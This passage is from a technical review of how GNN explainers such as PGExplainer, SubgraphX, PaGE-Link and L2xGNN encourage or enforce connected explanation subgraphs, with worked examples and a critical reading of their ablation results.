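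The formula suits the first purpose well. If all nodes have a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 for any graph. As all the probabilities approach 1 together, the loss rises towards 1.41, so putting every node on one side is worse than leaving them all undecided. PGExplainer's penalty, by contrast, is lowest when everything is on one side. Yu and colleagues' loss also favours clear decisions once a good division exists. Dividing the path into halves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.54, and changing these to 1 and 0 lowers it to 0.29.

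The penalty does not guarantee a connected subgraph, so when the selected atoms of a molecule formed a disconnected one, Yu and colleagues evaluated only the largest piece.

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, reuse the loss in a GNN that classifies a graph by comparing its selected subgraph with learned examples of each class. They say the loss makes the subgraph more interpretable by making it compact. They give it a weight of 5 in their total loss, compared with 1 for the classification term and at most 0.1 for the two information terms.

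Their version computes the loss once for a whole batch of graphs, adding up the tables of all the graphs before normalizing the rows. Suppose a batch contains two molecules, and the network selects every atom of the first and none of the second. This selection cuts no edges, so the normalized table equals the identity matrix and the loss is zero. A loss computed separately for each molecule would be high as the probabilities neared either outcome. The batch version can thus permit the collapse that Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid, as long as different graphs collapse in opposite directions. Graphs with many edges also count for more in the total, so a scattered selection in a small molecule may have little effect on the loss.

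### Why local agreement does not add up to connectedness

Ties also occur without the path's two ends, where a piece has a boundary on only one side. Suppose the explanation is either a ring of six nodes or two separate triangles, and each of the six nodes has one further edge, which leads out of the explanation. Both versions have six kept edges and six edges leading out, and at each of the six nodes one pair of edges agrees and two pairs disagree. PGExplainer's penalty is therefore the same for the ring and the triangles, and so is Yu and colleagues' loss, provided that the rest of the graph has the same number of edges and the same local structure.

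Both formulas combine information about edges and their immediate neighbours. Two kept edges belong to the same piece if a path of kept edges joins them, and that path may run far beyond either edge's neighbourhood. Strong agreement within neighbourhoods makes a long break less likely, but the kept edges can still form separate pieces however many neighbourhoods agree.

One example is the molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with nitro groups at opposite corners. Without its hydrogen atoms, it has 12 atoms and 12 bonds. If a GNN relies on the two nitro groups and ignores the ring, the explanation could consist of the two groups alone, in two separate pieces. Connecting them would require adding the two bonds between the groups and the ring, and the three bonds along one side of the ring.

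Of the molecule's 16 pairs of adjacent bonds, four disagree whether the explanation keeps only the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds or also the bonds connecting the two groups. PGExplainer's penalty is 12.23 for both explanations, so the size penalty favours the smaller, disconnected one. Yu and colleagues' loss is meant to favour connected explanations, but it is 0.348 for the disconnected explanation and 0.721 for the connected one. The connected explanation has the higher loss because it leaves out only two atoms, and half of their edge-ends belong to cut edges. In this invented case, the disconnected explanation is also the more faithful one.

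The algebraic connectivity of a graph, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from its edges, is zero if the graph has two or more pieces and positive if it is connected. Using it as a penalty would raise other problems. A soft mask never removes an edge completely, so it can't split a connected graph. Each unselected node would also count as a separate piece unless the calculation covered only selected nodes, which change during training.

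### PaGE-Link's search for paths

In link prediction, a GNN estimates whether an edge missing from the graph should exist, for instance between a user and a product. Some explainers for this task look for paths explicitly. *PaGE-Link* (2023) explains a prediction with short paths from the source node $s$ to the target node $t$. It works on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of edges and several types of nodes, such as users, products and product attributes.

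PaGE-Link begins with the part of the graph around $s$ and $t$ that the GNN can use. It then repeatedly removes nodes with fewer than $k$ neighbours, but never $s$ or $t$. With $k=2$, this removes dead ends, which can't lie on a path between $s$ and $t$. A higher $k$ removes more nodes and could break every path, though the paper describes this as very unlikely.

Next, PaGE-Link learns an edge mask with the usual prediction term and a path term. Leaving out the notation for edge types, the path term is

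$$\mathcal{L}_{path}=-\alpha\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{path}}M_e+\beta\sum_{e\notin\mathcal{E}_{path}}M_e,$$

where $M_e$ is the trainable number behind edge $e$'s mask weight and $\mathcal{E}_{path}$ is the set of edges on the currently best paths. The term raises $M_e$ for every edge in the set and lowers it for every other edge. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the strength of the two forces.

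To find the best paths, PaGE-Link scores each edge that leads to a node $v$ by

$$\mathrm{Score}(e)=\log\sigma(M_e)-\log D_v,$$

where $D_v$ is the number of edges at $v$. A path's score is the sum over its edges. Since every edge adds a negative number or zero, long paths tend to score badly, and so do paths through nodes with many edges. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, treats the negative score as a distance. PaGE-Link puts the edges of the five shortest paths into $\mathcal{E}_{path}$, updates the mask and searches again. A path with high weights thus gains further weight, unless the prediction term pulls it down. After training, one last search returns the best paths that fit the size budget.

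The penalty on busy nodes assumes that paths through them are less informative. In the paper's example, a system recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies. A path through the attribute "vanilla" explains more than one through "grocery", which applies to countless products. Suppose that "vanilla" has 5 edges and "grocery" has 100. This difference in degree counts as much as a factor of 20 in the mask weights. If the two edges on the grocery route each have a weight of 0.85 and those on the vanilla route only 0.2, the product of the weights is about 18 times larger for grocery, but the method still selects the vanilla route. That route may well be easier to accept as a reason, but it is selected here more because of the node degrees in the graph than because of the GNN.

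PaGE-Link guarantees connected explanations because all its paths contain both $s$ and $t$. The final search imposes this connectivity as a constraint, so the guarantee would hold even without the path term, which is a penalty that shapes the weights during training.

That constraint doesn't follow from how the GNN computes its prediction. These GNNs compute one vector for $s$ and another for $t$, then combine them, for example with an inner product. Evidence around $t$ can therefore raise the score without any path to $s$, much as distant parts of a molecule can both contribute through pooling. A GNN might recommend a product to almost everyone because so many people have bought it. The most faithful explanation would then be the cluster of purchases around the product, but PaGE-Link would still return paths from the user. The paper notes that pairs with a predicted link usually have many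 paths between them, so the search can find paths whether or not the GNN relied on them.

### RAW-Explainer's random walk

*RAW-Explainer* falls between learning a mask and listing paths. The paper considers listing paths computationally demanding and limited in what it can express. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Given a head and a relation, the GNN has to find the missing tail. The prediction term rewards a mask for preserving the true tail, even where the GNN originally predicted a different one.

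The connectivity term starts with a random walk over the graph. At each step, the walker either follows an edge or, with a fixed probability, jumps back to one of several starting points: the query's head and the $m$ tails that a separate GNN, trained on graphs with missing edges, ranks highest. Edges with larger mask weights attract the walker more. After many steps, the share of time it spends at each entity settles down, and RAW-Explainer takes the $l$ entities with the largest shares. An edge is inside the walked region, $\mathcal{E}_{in}$, if both its ends are among them. All other edges are in $\mathcal{E}_{out}$. The penalty is

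$$\mathcal{L}_{PPR}=\beta_{out}\,\bar\omega_{out}-\beta_{in}\,\bar\omega_{in},$$

where $\bar\omega_{in}$ and $\bar\omega_{out}$ are the average mask weights of the edges inside and outside the region, and the two coefficients set the balance. It lowers the loss when the average inside is high and the average outside is low. The walk also determines the final explanation, since RAW-Explainer draws it from the top-ranked entities and their edges.

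Unlike a comparison of adjacent edges, a walk can carry information over long distances, but the mask has limited control over the walk. RAW-Explainer converts weights into step probabilities with a softmax, so each option's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its weight. If a single relation links each pair of entities, the weights lie between 0 and 1, and the walk is at most about 2.72 times as likely to take one edge as another from the same entity. Much of the region's shape therefore comes from the original graph.

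The region also doesn't have to be connected. Suppose the head and one predicted tail are the only starting points, and the only route between them is six steps long. Each also has three other neighbours with no further edges, and all mask weights are equal. With a 15% chance of jumping back to a starting point at each step, the ten most visited entities are the head, the tail, their six other neighbours and the first entity on the route from either end. The three entities in the middle of the route are left out, so the region is split in two.

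The walked region then has two pieces, and the edges that would join them are in $\mathcal{E}_{out}$, so the penalty lowers their weights. The prediction term may prevent this from disconnecting the explanation. NBFNet, the main GNN in the paper's experiments, finds tails by passing information along paths from the head, so losing the only route to the correct tail would damage the prediction. Path-based explanations are better justified for such a model than for one that computes the vectors for the two ends separately.

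## Experiments with and without a penalty

In theory, a connectivity penalty can leave an explanation in pieces, or turn two pieces into one by deleting evidence. Only experiments can show how often this happens. The obvious one is an ablation, which compares the results of the same method with and without the penalty. PGExplainer's penalty and the cut-based loss were each tested this way by their inventors, and Seo and colleagues ran another ablation when they reused the cut-based loss. The three groups measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of a penalty's effect.

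### PGExplainer's pictures and its count of pieces

Luo and colleagues left the connectivity penalty out of their main experiments in 2020, so PGExplainer's headline accuracy doesn't measure the penalty's effect. They tested the penalty in an appendix, on a noisier version of BA-Shapes, the graph with 80 planted houses. The number of noisy edges was 20% of the number of nodes, or 140 edges for 700 nodes. They explained a single instance with the penalty's coefficient at several values between 0 and 10, and drew the results.

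Judging by eye, Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer tended to return a connected subgraph with the penalty on. Without it, PGExplainer could pick out separate groups of edges, although they note that these edges also lay inside motifs. In a graph with 80 house motifs, a random edge can bring a second house within the GNN's reach, and the GNN may well use it. The pictures therefore show that the penalty can change the shape of an explanation, but not that the edges it removed were noise. The same appendix plots accuracy against the coefficient on the synthetic datasets for the size and entropy penalties, but it has only pictures for the connectivity penalty.

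The 2024 journal version describes the picture test again with the same range of coefficients, although the formula had changed and the same coefficient can now mean a much stronger penalty. Luo and colleagues also counted pieces on two more synthetic graphs: Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and Tree-Grid, which has 80 three-by-three grids instead. They report a drop from 1.62 pieces per explanation to 1.50 and call it an improvement of 20%.

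The 20% is the drop in the average number of pieces beyond the first, from 0.62 to 0.50. The average number of pieces itself fell by 7%, or about one piece for every eight explanations. Each disconnected explanation has at least one extra piece, so at most 62% of explanations were disconnected without the penalty and at most 50% with it. If every disconnected explanation had exactly two pieces, half of the explanations were still disconnected with the penalty.

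Both graphs are used for node classification, where Ying and colleagues expected small connected explanations. PGExplainer's explanations average 1.62 pieces, so they aren't reliably connected. Lost bridges or a fixed number of edges could be the reason.

The count doesn't show whether the penalty closed gaps or only removed small pieces, or how it affected faithfulness. Luo and colleagues had a suitable test for faithfulness in the same paper. They deleted edges in order of their mask weight and recorded how quickly the GNN's accuracy fell, reasoning that deleting important edges should lower it most. They ran this test on BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid without the connectivity penalty. A second run on Tree-Grid with the penalty would have shown whether the connected explanations were more or less faithful.

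In another 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues call the penalty ad hoc and describe its effectiveness as "marginal in more complicated datasets". Dongsheng Luo, the first author of both PGExplainer papers, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism doesn't come only from rivals. However, Huang and colleagues give no figures and don't specify whether the marginal effect was on the number of pieces or on accuracy. They attribute the remark to a 2021 paper by Shan and colleagues, who had proposed their own explainer. The remark is therefore weak evidence by itself, although a drop from 1.62 to 1.50 on two simple synthetic graphs is consistent with it.

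### Yu and colleagues' molecules

The most detailed figures come from Yu and colleagues, who used molecules from ZINC, a dataset of 250,000 compounds. They studied four properties. QED is a score from 0 to 1 for how drug-like a molecule is, and DRD2 is the probability that the molecule acts on a certain dopamine receptor. HLM-CLint and MLM-CLint are estimates of the molecule's stability in human and mouse liver preparations, on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

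Yu and colleagues' method selects a fragment of each molecule. They measured the property bias, which is the absolute difference between the fragment's property and the whole molecule's, so lower is better. They also counted the pieces in each fragment, for their method and two baselines. The baselines keep the 50% or 70% of atoms with the highest attention weights. A GNN learns these weights to set how much each atom counts in pooling.

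| Property | Bias without the loss | Bias with the loss | Pieces, attention 50% | Pieces, attention 70% | Pieces with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QED | 0.46 | 0.38 | 3.38 | 2.04 | 1.57 |
| DRD2 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1.08 |
| HLM-CLint | 0.45 | 0.37 | 3.11 | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| MLM-CLint | 1.58 | 0.72 | 5.16 | 3.00 | 2.06 |

The bias is lower with the connectivity loss for all four properties, by more than half for DRD2 and MLM-CLint and by about a sixth for the other two. For MLM-CLint, it falls from 1.58 to 0.72 on the logarithmic scale, or from a factor of 38 to a factor of about 5.

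The cause of the improvement is less clear. Training became unstable without the connectivity loss, and Yu and colleagues had to try several random starting points to get results. If they kept the best of these, the comparison favours the version without the loss, and the loss may help more than the table suggests. But it may help by steadying training, which has little to do with connected fragments. A fairer control would replace the loss with a term that also pushes each atom's probability towards 0 or 1 but ignores the bonds. If the bias stayed low with this term, connectedness would not explain the improvement.

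The ablation's effect is also not specific to connectivity. Yu and colleagues removed the term that limits how much information the fragment carries about the whole molecule, and this too raised the bias for all four properties. For DRD2 and HLM-CLint, it raised the bias more than removing the connectivity loss did.

The piece counts don't isolate the loss's effect on connectedness, because they include no version of Yu and colleagues' method without the loss. They compare the method with attention baselines that differ from it in many other respects, including how many atoms they keep. Raising the share of atoms the attention baseline keeps from 50% to 70%, with no penalty, lowers its average for MLM-CLint from 5.16 pieces to 3.00. Yu and colleagues' method doesn't keep a fixed share of atoms, so part of its advantage could come from selecting larger fragments. Even with the loss, it averages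 more than two pieces for both liver properties.

Yu and colleagues also added 30% redundant edges to the molecules in MUTAG, a dataset labelled for mutagenicity, and checked how many of the edges their method selected were real. For their method, 69% were real, against 64% and 68% for the attention baselines. All three figures are below the 77% that picking edges at random would give if a molecule has 30 false edges for every 100 real ones. Yu and colleagues didn't run this test without the connectivity loss, so we can't tell whether the loss made their method better or worse at finding real edges.

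### Scoring only the largest piece

Another problem with the property bias is that Yu and colleagues score only the largest piece of a disconnected selection. This is practical, since a property such as drug-likeness belongs to a single molecule and not to separate fragments. But it builds a preference for connected explanations into the score.

Suppose two versions of a method each select 12 equally informative atoms, one in a single piece and the other in three pieces of four. The first version's score uses all 12 atoms, while the second's uses only four. Drug-likeness depends partly on molecular weight, so the four-atom piece will probably be further from the original molecule in drug-likeness for that reason alone. If removing the connectivity loss produces more pieces, as its designers expect, the property bias can rise even when the selection as a whole is just as good. Scores for the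 complete selections are needed to tell how much of a rise comes from the split into pieces and how much from a worse choice of atoms.

Ying and colleagues suggested the same rule as a clean-up step for GNNExplainer. After this step every explanation has one piece, so counting pieces no longer shows whether the mask was connected or scattered before. A penalty would therefore appear to have no effect on connectedness, although it might still affect how much of the original selection the step keeps.

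The largest piece also isn't necessarily the most important one. An explainer might correctly select the three atoms of a nitro group but also select a chain of five carbon atoms by mistake. If the two aren't connected, the rule keeps the chain and discards the nitro group. Luo and colleagues show a mutagenic molecule for which GNNExplainer selected the carbon rings and part of one nitro group. Carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they don't distinguish the two classes. When such a selection is disconnected, keeping the largest piece would tend to keep the ring and remove the atoms that do distinguish them. Ranking the pieces by their total mask weight, or by their effect on the prediction, would at least base the choice on evidence instead of size.

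### When the penalty changes the model

PGExplainer explains a GNN that is already trained, so adding a penalty changes the explanation but not the GNN. In the models of Yu and colleagues and of Seo and colleagues, subgraph selection is part of the classifier, so removing the penalty means comparing two different classifiers, each with its own explanations.

Seo and colleagues removed the connectivity loss from their model and charted the effect on its performance. They report that the loss has "a significant impact on the performance" but give no number in the text. They think this is because the subgraphs relevant to a label are often connected in real datasets, so the loss steers the model towards realistic ones. They may be right, but higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. The loss could also help by stabilising training, as in Yu and colleagues' model, or by preventing the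 classifier from relying on accidental combinations of atoms.

Accuracy also doesn't measure faithfulness. A classifier can become more accurate by relying on better evidence while its explanations reflect that evidence only as faithfully as before. The gain is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but it isn't a reason to add a penalty to an explainer for an already-trained GNN.

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to interpret on the smaller datasets. Seo and colleagues hold back a tenth of the 188 molecules in their version of MUTAG for testing, so one molecule changes accuracy by about five percentage points. Over ten runs, the complete model averaged 85% on this dataset, with a spread of about seven points either way.

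Seo and colleagues illustrate the effect of the connectivity loss by drawing the subgraphs selected for MUTAG molecules at several strengths of the loss. Without it, the subgraphs tended to consist of separate components scattered across the molecule, which they call unrealistic. Together with PGExplainer's pictures, this suggests that both penalties reduce fragmentation in at least some cases, but pictures of a few molecules don't show how often. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has no knowledge of chemistry and may select something that isn't an existing functional group. The connectivity loss doesn't change that, because a connected set of atoms can include only part of a functional group.

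### Scores that ignore the shape of an explanation

Most papers on explainers don't count the pieces in an explanation. Their standard score on synthetic graphs is edge AUC, which Luo and colleagues used for PGExplainer's main results. It treats every edge in a motif as correct and every other edge as wrong. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher mask weight than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting as half.

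The AUC doesn't depend on which edges touch. For example, a target node in Tree-Cycles might have a neighbourhood of 20 edges, six of which form the ring. Suppose a mask ranks five ring edges first, then one outside edge, then the last ring edge, then everything else. Only one of the 6 × 14 = 84 pairs of a ring edge and an outside edge is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 83/84, or 0.988. An explanation made of the top six edges contains five ring edges and the outside edge. It has one piece if the outside edge is attached to the ring and two if that edge lies elsewhere in the tree, but the AUC is the same either way.

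A penalty that replaced the stray edge with an attached one would thus reduce the number of pieces without changing the AUC. Conversely, if the explanation consists of the top seven edges, swapping the ranks of the stray edge and the last ring edge raises the AUC to 1 but leaves the same seven edges in the same number of pieces. A change in connectedness affects the AUC only when it also changes how motif edges rank against the other edges.

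When the planted answer has several separate pieces, connecting the explanation can lower its AUC. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a molecule with nitro groups at opposite corners of a carbon ring, the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the correct answers and the other eight bonds are wrong. A mask that gives the four bonds a weight of 1 and everything else 0 has a perfect AUC of 1, although its explanation has two pieces. Joining the pieces means also giving a weight of 1 to the five bonds on a path between the groups. Each correct bond then ties with five wrong ones and outranks three, and the AUC drops to 0.69.

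*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark, doesn't fill this gap. It compares two kinds of perturbation methods. Factual explainers look for the smallest subgraph that is enough to give the same prediction, and counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change to the graph that gives a different one. For factual explanations, the benchmark measures their size, how often they preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, how much they vary when the graph or the settings change slightly, and how well a GNN does when retrained on them. None of these measures shows whether an explanation is connected.

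Kosan and colleagues list connectivity among the constraints of several factual methods, including PGExplainer. Anyone comparing explainers from such a list could easily credit the connectivity penalty with results it didn't affect. Comparing PGExplainer with GNNExplainer can't isolate the penalty's effect anyway, because they also produce their masks differently.

The benchmark does include connectedness for counterfactuals, as part of feasibility. If every graph in a field is connected, the graph must stay connected after a proposed change. A recommendation to alter a molecule is of little use if it splits the molecule in two. Kosan and colleagues find that current counterfactual explainers often violate such constraints. But the requirement applies only to the graph that remains after the change, so the edges that the explainer proposes to remove may still be scattered across the original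 graph.

### Fragments that the GNN has never seen

Judging a penalty by feeding the explanation back into the GNN has the advantage of testing the GNN's own response without requiring a planted motif. But fragments may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the whole graphs in the training data, and the GNN may then give a wrong answer whatever evidence they contain.

Seo and colleagues kept the half of each molecule's atoms that their model rated most important and measured how far accuracy fell compared with the whole molecule, then did the same with the other half. Across four properties, the best version of their model lost between 38 and 54 percentage points on the selected half, and between 64 and 80 on the rest. Accuracy was higher on the selected half for every property, by 19 to 40 points, so the ratings carry information. Even so, the model was wrong on a large share of molecules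 when it saw only the atoms it supposedly relied on. Either half a molecule leaves out important evidence, or the model handles half-molecules badly, and this test can't distinguish the two.

The same test gives a rough comparison between Yu and colleagues' method, which has a connectivity loss, and GNNExplainer, which does not. Yu and colleagues' method lost slightly more accuracy for three of the four properties and slightly less for the fourth, with all gaps below three points. The two methods differ in far more than this loss, but the results show no sign that a connectivity loss makes an explainer clearly more faithful.

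Whether a fragment passes can depend on whether the tester deletes the other atoms or only masks edges, a choice that papers may not mention. Suppose that a GNN averages the atoms' vectors and predicts that a molecule is mutagenic when a certain entry in the average is above 0.4. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, the six atoms of the two nitro groups each have a 1 in that entry, and the six ring atoms each have a 0. The whole molecule averages 0.5, so the GNN predicts that it is mutagenic. An explanation with just one nitro group averages 1 and passes if the tester deletes all the other atoms. If the tester masks the edges and leaves the atoms in place, and for simplicity only that group keeps its 1s, the same selected bonds give an average of 3/12, or 0.25, and the explanation fails.

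Molecules in a training set are normally connected, so a connected fragment is likely to resemble the GNN's training data more closely than several loose fragments with the same total number of atoms. The connected fragment may preserve the prediction more often for that reason alone. A penalty could then appear to improve faithfulness when it has only made the test easier.

Tests that remove the explanation can have the opposite bias and favor disconnected explanations. On a path of eight nodes, deleting nodes 1 and 2 leaves a single path of six, while deleting nodes 3 and 6 leaves three separate pairs. If the GNN is less accurate on disconnected graphs, the second deletion will reduce its accuracy more, and the scattered explanation will appear more important than the compact one even if none of the deleted nodes carried any evidence. An ablation that reported both kinds of test could therefore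 find that a penalty improved explanations' scores when they were kept and worsened them when they were removed, only because it changed their shape.

A researcher could estimate this effect by feeding the GNN random connected fragments and random disconnected ones, all the same size as the explanations, and comparing its accuracy on the two sets. Any difference would show how much the GNN's response depends on the fragments' shape. The researcher could then run an ablation to check whether a penalty improves the score by more than this difference.

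Another option is to train a new GNN on the explanations alone and divide its accuracy by the original's, as Kosan and colleagues do. The new GNN is trained on fragments, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. But it can also learn to use evidence that the original GNN ignored. For example, if the invented explainer signals mutagenicity with two scattered backbone bonds, a new GNN could learn this code perfectly and match or beat the original's accuracy, although the two bonds had nothing to do with the original prediction.

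## Explainers that allow only connected subgraphs

Unlike a penalty, a connectivity constraint guarantees a connected explanation. Some constrained explainers start with the whole graph and remove parts of it, while others start with a single node or edge and add to it.

### Cutting down the graph: SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for the highest-scoring connected subgraph below a size limit. It removes nodes one at a time, along with their edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so every subgraph in the search is connected.

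In the earlier graph, A, B and C form a triangle and a chain runs from C through D and E to F. Removing D leaves the triangle and the edge EF. SubgraphX keeps the triangle, so this one step removes three nodes from the explanation. Removing C instead leaves the edge AB and the chain DEF, and SubgraphX keeps the chain.

There are too many orders of removal to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each run starts with the whole graph and removes nodes until the subgraph is small enough. At each step it chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

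$$Q(a)+\lambda R(a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs from earlier runs that made this removal, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after the removal, and $C(a)$ is the number of times earlier runs made it. The second term favours removals that have rarely been tried, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. After 20 runs, SubgraphX returns the best small subgraph it has found.

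Keeping only the largest piece can make a small motif hard to isolate. Suppose a five-node house is attached by one edge to a base of 20 nodes. If SubgraphX removes the base node next to the house, it will usually keep the rest of the base and discard the house. It keeps the house only if no remaining piece of the base is larger, so the search has to shrink the base first.

SubgraphX scores each candidate by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a group's result. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player, and each other node within the GNN's range of it counts as another. For a random set $S$ of the other players, SubgraphX computes

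$$f(S\cup\{G_i\})-f(S),$$

where $f$ is the GNN's probability for the predicted class. It leaves players out by setting their features to zero, and it averages the result over 100 random sets.

This score can detect joint effects. Suppose a GNN gives a probability of 1 if a molecule has both a carbon ring and a nitro group, and 0 otherwise. The GNN therefore gives the ring alone a probability of 0. If the nitro group is the only other player, it is present in half of the sets, so the ring gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for its part in the prediction. But this value doesn't show whether the ring is enough for the prediction, or that the explanation leaves out the nitro group.

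SubgraphX's search is slow even though it considers only 12 nodes for removal at each step. It uses 100 sets per candidate and two GNN evaluations per set, so one step can take 2,400 evaluations. Yuan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the 12 nodes on 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. Choosing the nodes with the fewest edges took 107 seconds on average, and deleting the resulting explanation lowered the GNN's probability by 0.66. Choosing those with the most edges took 22 seconds, with a drop of 0.61.

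### Growing from a starting point

RG-Explainer, proposed by Shan and colleagues in 2021, builds its explanation by adding one neighbouring node at a time. As Longa and colleagues describe it, one component chooses the starting node, another adds nodes, and a third learns when to stop. Reinforcement learning trains all three. The reward favours subgraphs that preserve the prediction, have few nodes and don't stretch far across the graph.

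Rewarding the finished subgraph, instead of judging each step separately, lets RG-Explainer learn to add a useless node to reach a useful one behind it. The reward still discourages long chains of useless nodes, because they increase the subgraph's size and length.

GFlowExplainer, from 2023, also builds subgraphs node by node, but it learns to generate them with probabilities proportional to their reward instead of looking only for the best one. Training it requires identifying which smaller subgraphs could have led to the current one. To keep every step connected, GFlowExplainer rules out cut vertices, which are nodes whose removal would split the current subgraph, as the last node added. In the six-node graph, C, D and E are cut vertices, so the last node added must have been A, B or F.

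*GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains GNNs that label single nodes by growing a subgraph from the target node, one edge at a time. At each step, it adds the edge that raises the subgraph's importance most, and it stops when no edges are left or the importance falls. The importance depends on how groups of edges work together. For each group of two or more edges, GISExplainer computes the Shapley value of the group treated as a single player and subtracts the Shapley values of its edges treated as separate players. It adds up the absolute values of these differences, so groups that lower the GNN's confidence count too.

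Growing from the target is enough to keep the explanation connected. GISExplainer also has a connectivity check inside the Shapley calculation, which is there to save time:

$$\varphi(e)=\sum_{\substack{E'\subseteq E\setminus e\\ E'\text{ connected}}}\frac{(n-|E'|-1)!\,|E'|!}{n!}\,\big[g(E'\cup e)-g(E')\big].$$

Here $E$ is the set of $n$ edges under consideration, and $g$ is the GNN's confidence when it uses only the given edges. The sum skips every disconnected set $E'$. This saves a lot of computation on a path of ten edges, where only 55 of the 1,023 non-empty sets are connected, but none on a star of ten edges, where every set is connected because all the edges meet at one hub.

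On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, this optimisation cut the average time from 48,242 seconds to 3,154 in a test on five nodes. Even with the optimisation, the average on PubMed, a larger citation network, was 6,420 seconds, nearly two hours.

The check also changes the Shapley values it is supposed to make faster to compute. Suppose three edges in a row lead from the target to the only evidence, and the GNN's confidence is 1 with all three edges and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value of each edge is 1/3. With the check, the two outer edges keep their 1/3, but the middle edge gets 0. The middle edge makes a difference only when both outer edges are already present, and the sum skips that case because the outer edges aren't connected to each other. The check therefore ignores what an edge contributes by joining two others.

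### L2xGNN with and without the constraint

SubgraphX and GISExplainer differ from masking methods in many ways besides connectedness, so their results can't show what connectedness contributes. Serra and Niepert (2022) come much closer to isolating its effect in *L2xGNN*, where they trained the same system to select either any $k$ edges or $k$ edges that form a connected subgraph.

L2xGNN learns to explain and classify at the same time. One GNN computes a vector for each node, and each edge's weight is the inner product of its two endpoints' vectors. A selection rule turns these weights into a hard mask. Another GNN then classifies the graph, passing messages only along the selected edges.

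The unconstrained version selects the $k$ edges with the highest weights. The connected version starts with the highest-weighted edge and repeatedly adds the highest-weighted edge that touches the selection, until it has $k$ edges. This greedy rule guarantees a connected subgraph, but not the one with the highest total weight. On a path whose edges have weights 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with $k=3$, the unconstrained version selects 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 2.4 in two pieces. The greedy rule starts at 0.9 and has to add the 0.1 edge before it can reach 0.8, for a total of 1.8. The best connected selection is the last three edges, with a total of 2.1.

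Since gradient descent can't train a hard mask directly, L2xGNN estimates a gradient by solving the selection problem twice:

$$\nabla_\theta L\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\mathrm{opt}(\theta+\epsilon)-\mathrm{opt}(\theta'+\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ holds the edge weights, $\mathrm{opt}$ is the selection rule, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\theta'$ holds the weights after a shift of strength $\lambda$ that should lower the classification loss. Training raises the weight of any edge that appears only in the second selection. The formula uses only the selection rule's outputs, so the rule can include a connectivity constraint without a smooth approximation.

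Serra and Niepert call the explanations faithful by design because the classifier passes messages only along the selected edges. However, the GNN still pools the atoms outside the explanation, so they can influence the prediction. Some selected edges may also have no effect on the prediction.

They measured accuracy on six datasets with three common GNN designs, averaging over ten runs. MUTAG and YEAST contain molecules, DD and PROTEINS contain proteins, and the two IMDB datasets contain collaboration networks of film actors.

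| Dataset | GCN, any edges | GCN, connected | GIN, any edges | GIN, connected | GraphSAGE, any edges | GraphSAGE, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 71.9 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| MUTAG | 73.9 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| IMDB-B | 66.0 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| IMDB-M | 50.3 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| PROTEINS | 71.1 | 72.0 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
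| YEAST | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.1 |

Serra and Niepert conclude that the connected version does better on most datasets, but the table only weakly supports this. The connected version is ahead in nine comparisons, behind in eight and level in one. It leads on average, but the average difference is practically zero without three of the comparisons: GCN and GIN on IMDB-B, and GraphSAGE on MUTAG. Serra and Niepert argue that connectedness matters especially in chemistry, where connected atoms form functional groups. The connected version is ahead on MUTAG with all three GNNs, but its two largest gains are on IMDB-B, whose graphs are networks of actors.

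To evaluate the explanations themselves, they used two datasets with known motifs. BA-2Motifs consists of random graphs with either a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring attached. In MUTAG₀, a version of MUTAG, a carbon ring with a nitro group is the only motif that distinguishes the classes. They scored the selected edges by precision (the share that belong to the motif), recall (the share of the motif's edges that were selected) and F1, which combines the two.

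On MUTAG₀, the constraint raised F1 from 66.9% to 70.7%. On BA-2Motifs, it lowered F1 from 67.1% to 63.8%, although both motifs are connected and should suit it. The loss is clearer than the gain, because the standard deviations over five data splits were 1.0 and 2.0 points on BA-2Motifs but 4.3 and 3.5 on MUTAG₀, about the size of the gain. One possible reason for the loss is that the greedy rule has to use edges to reach the motif whenever it starts outside it.

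Much of the error on BA-2Motifs comes from selecting too many edges, not from disconnectedness. Both versions selected about 1.8 edges for every edge in the motif, based on the ratio of recall to precision, so even a selection that covered the whole motif would have a precision of only 55%. Both versions also classified over 99% of the graphs correctly on both datasets, so the differences between their explanations hardly affected their predictions.

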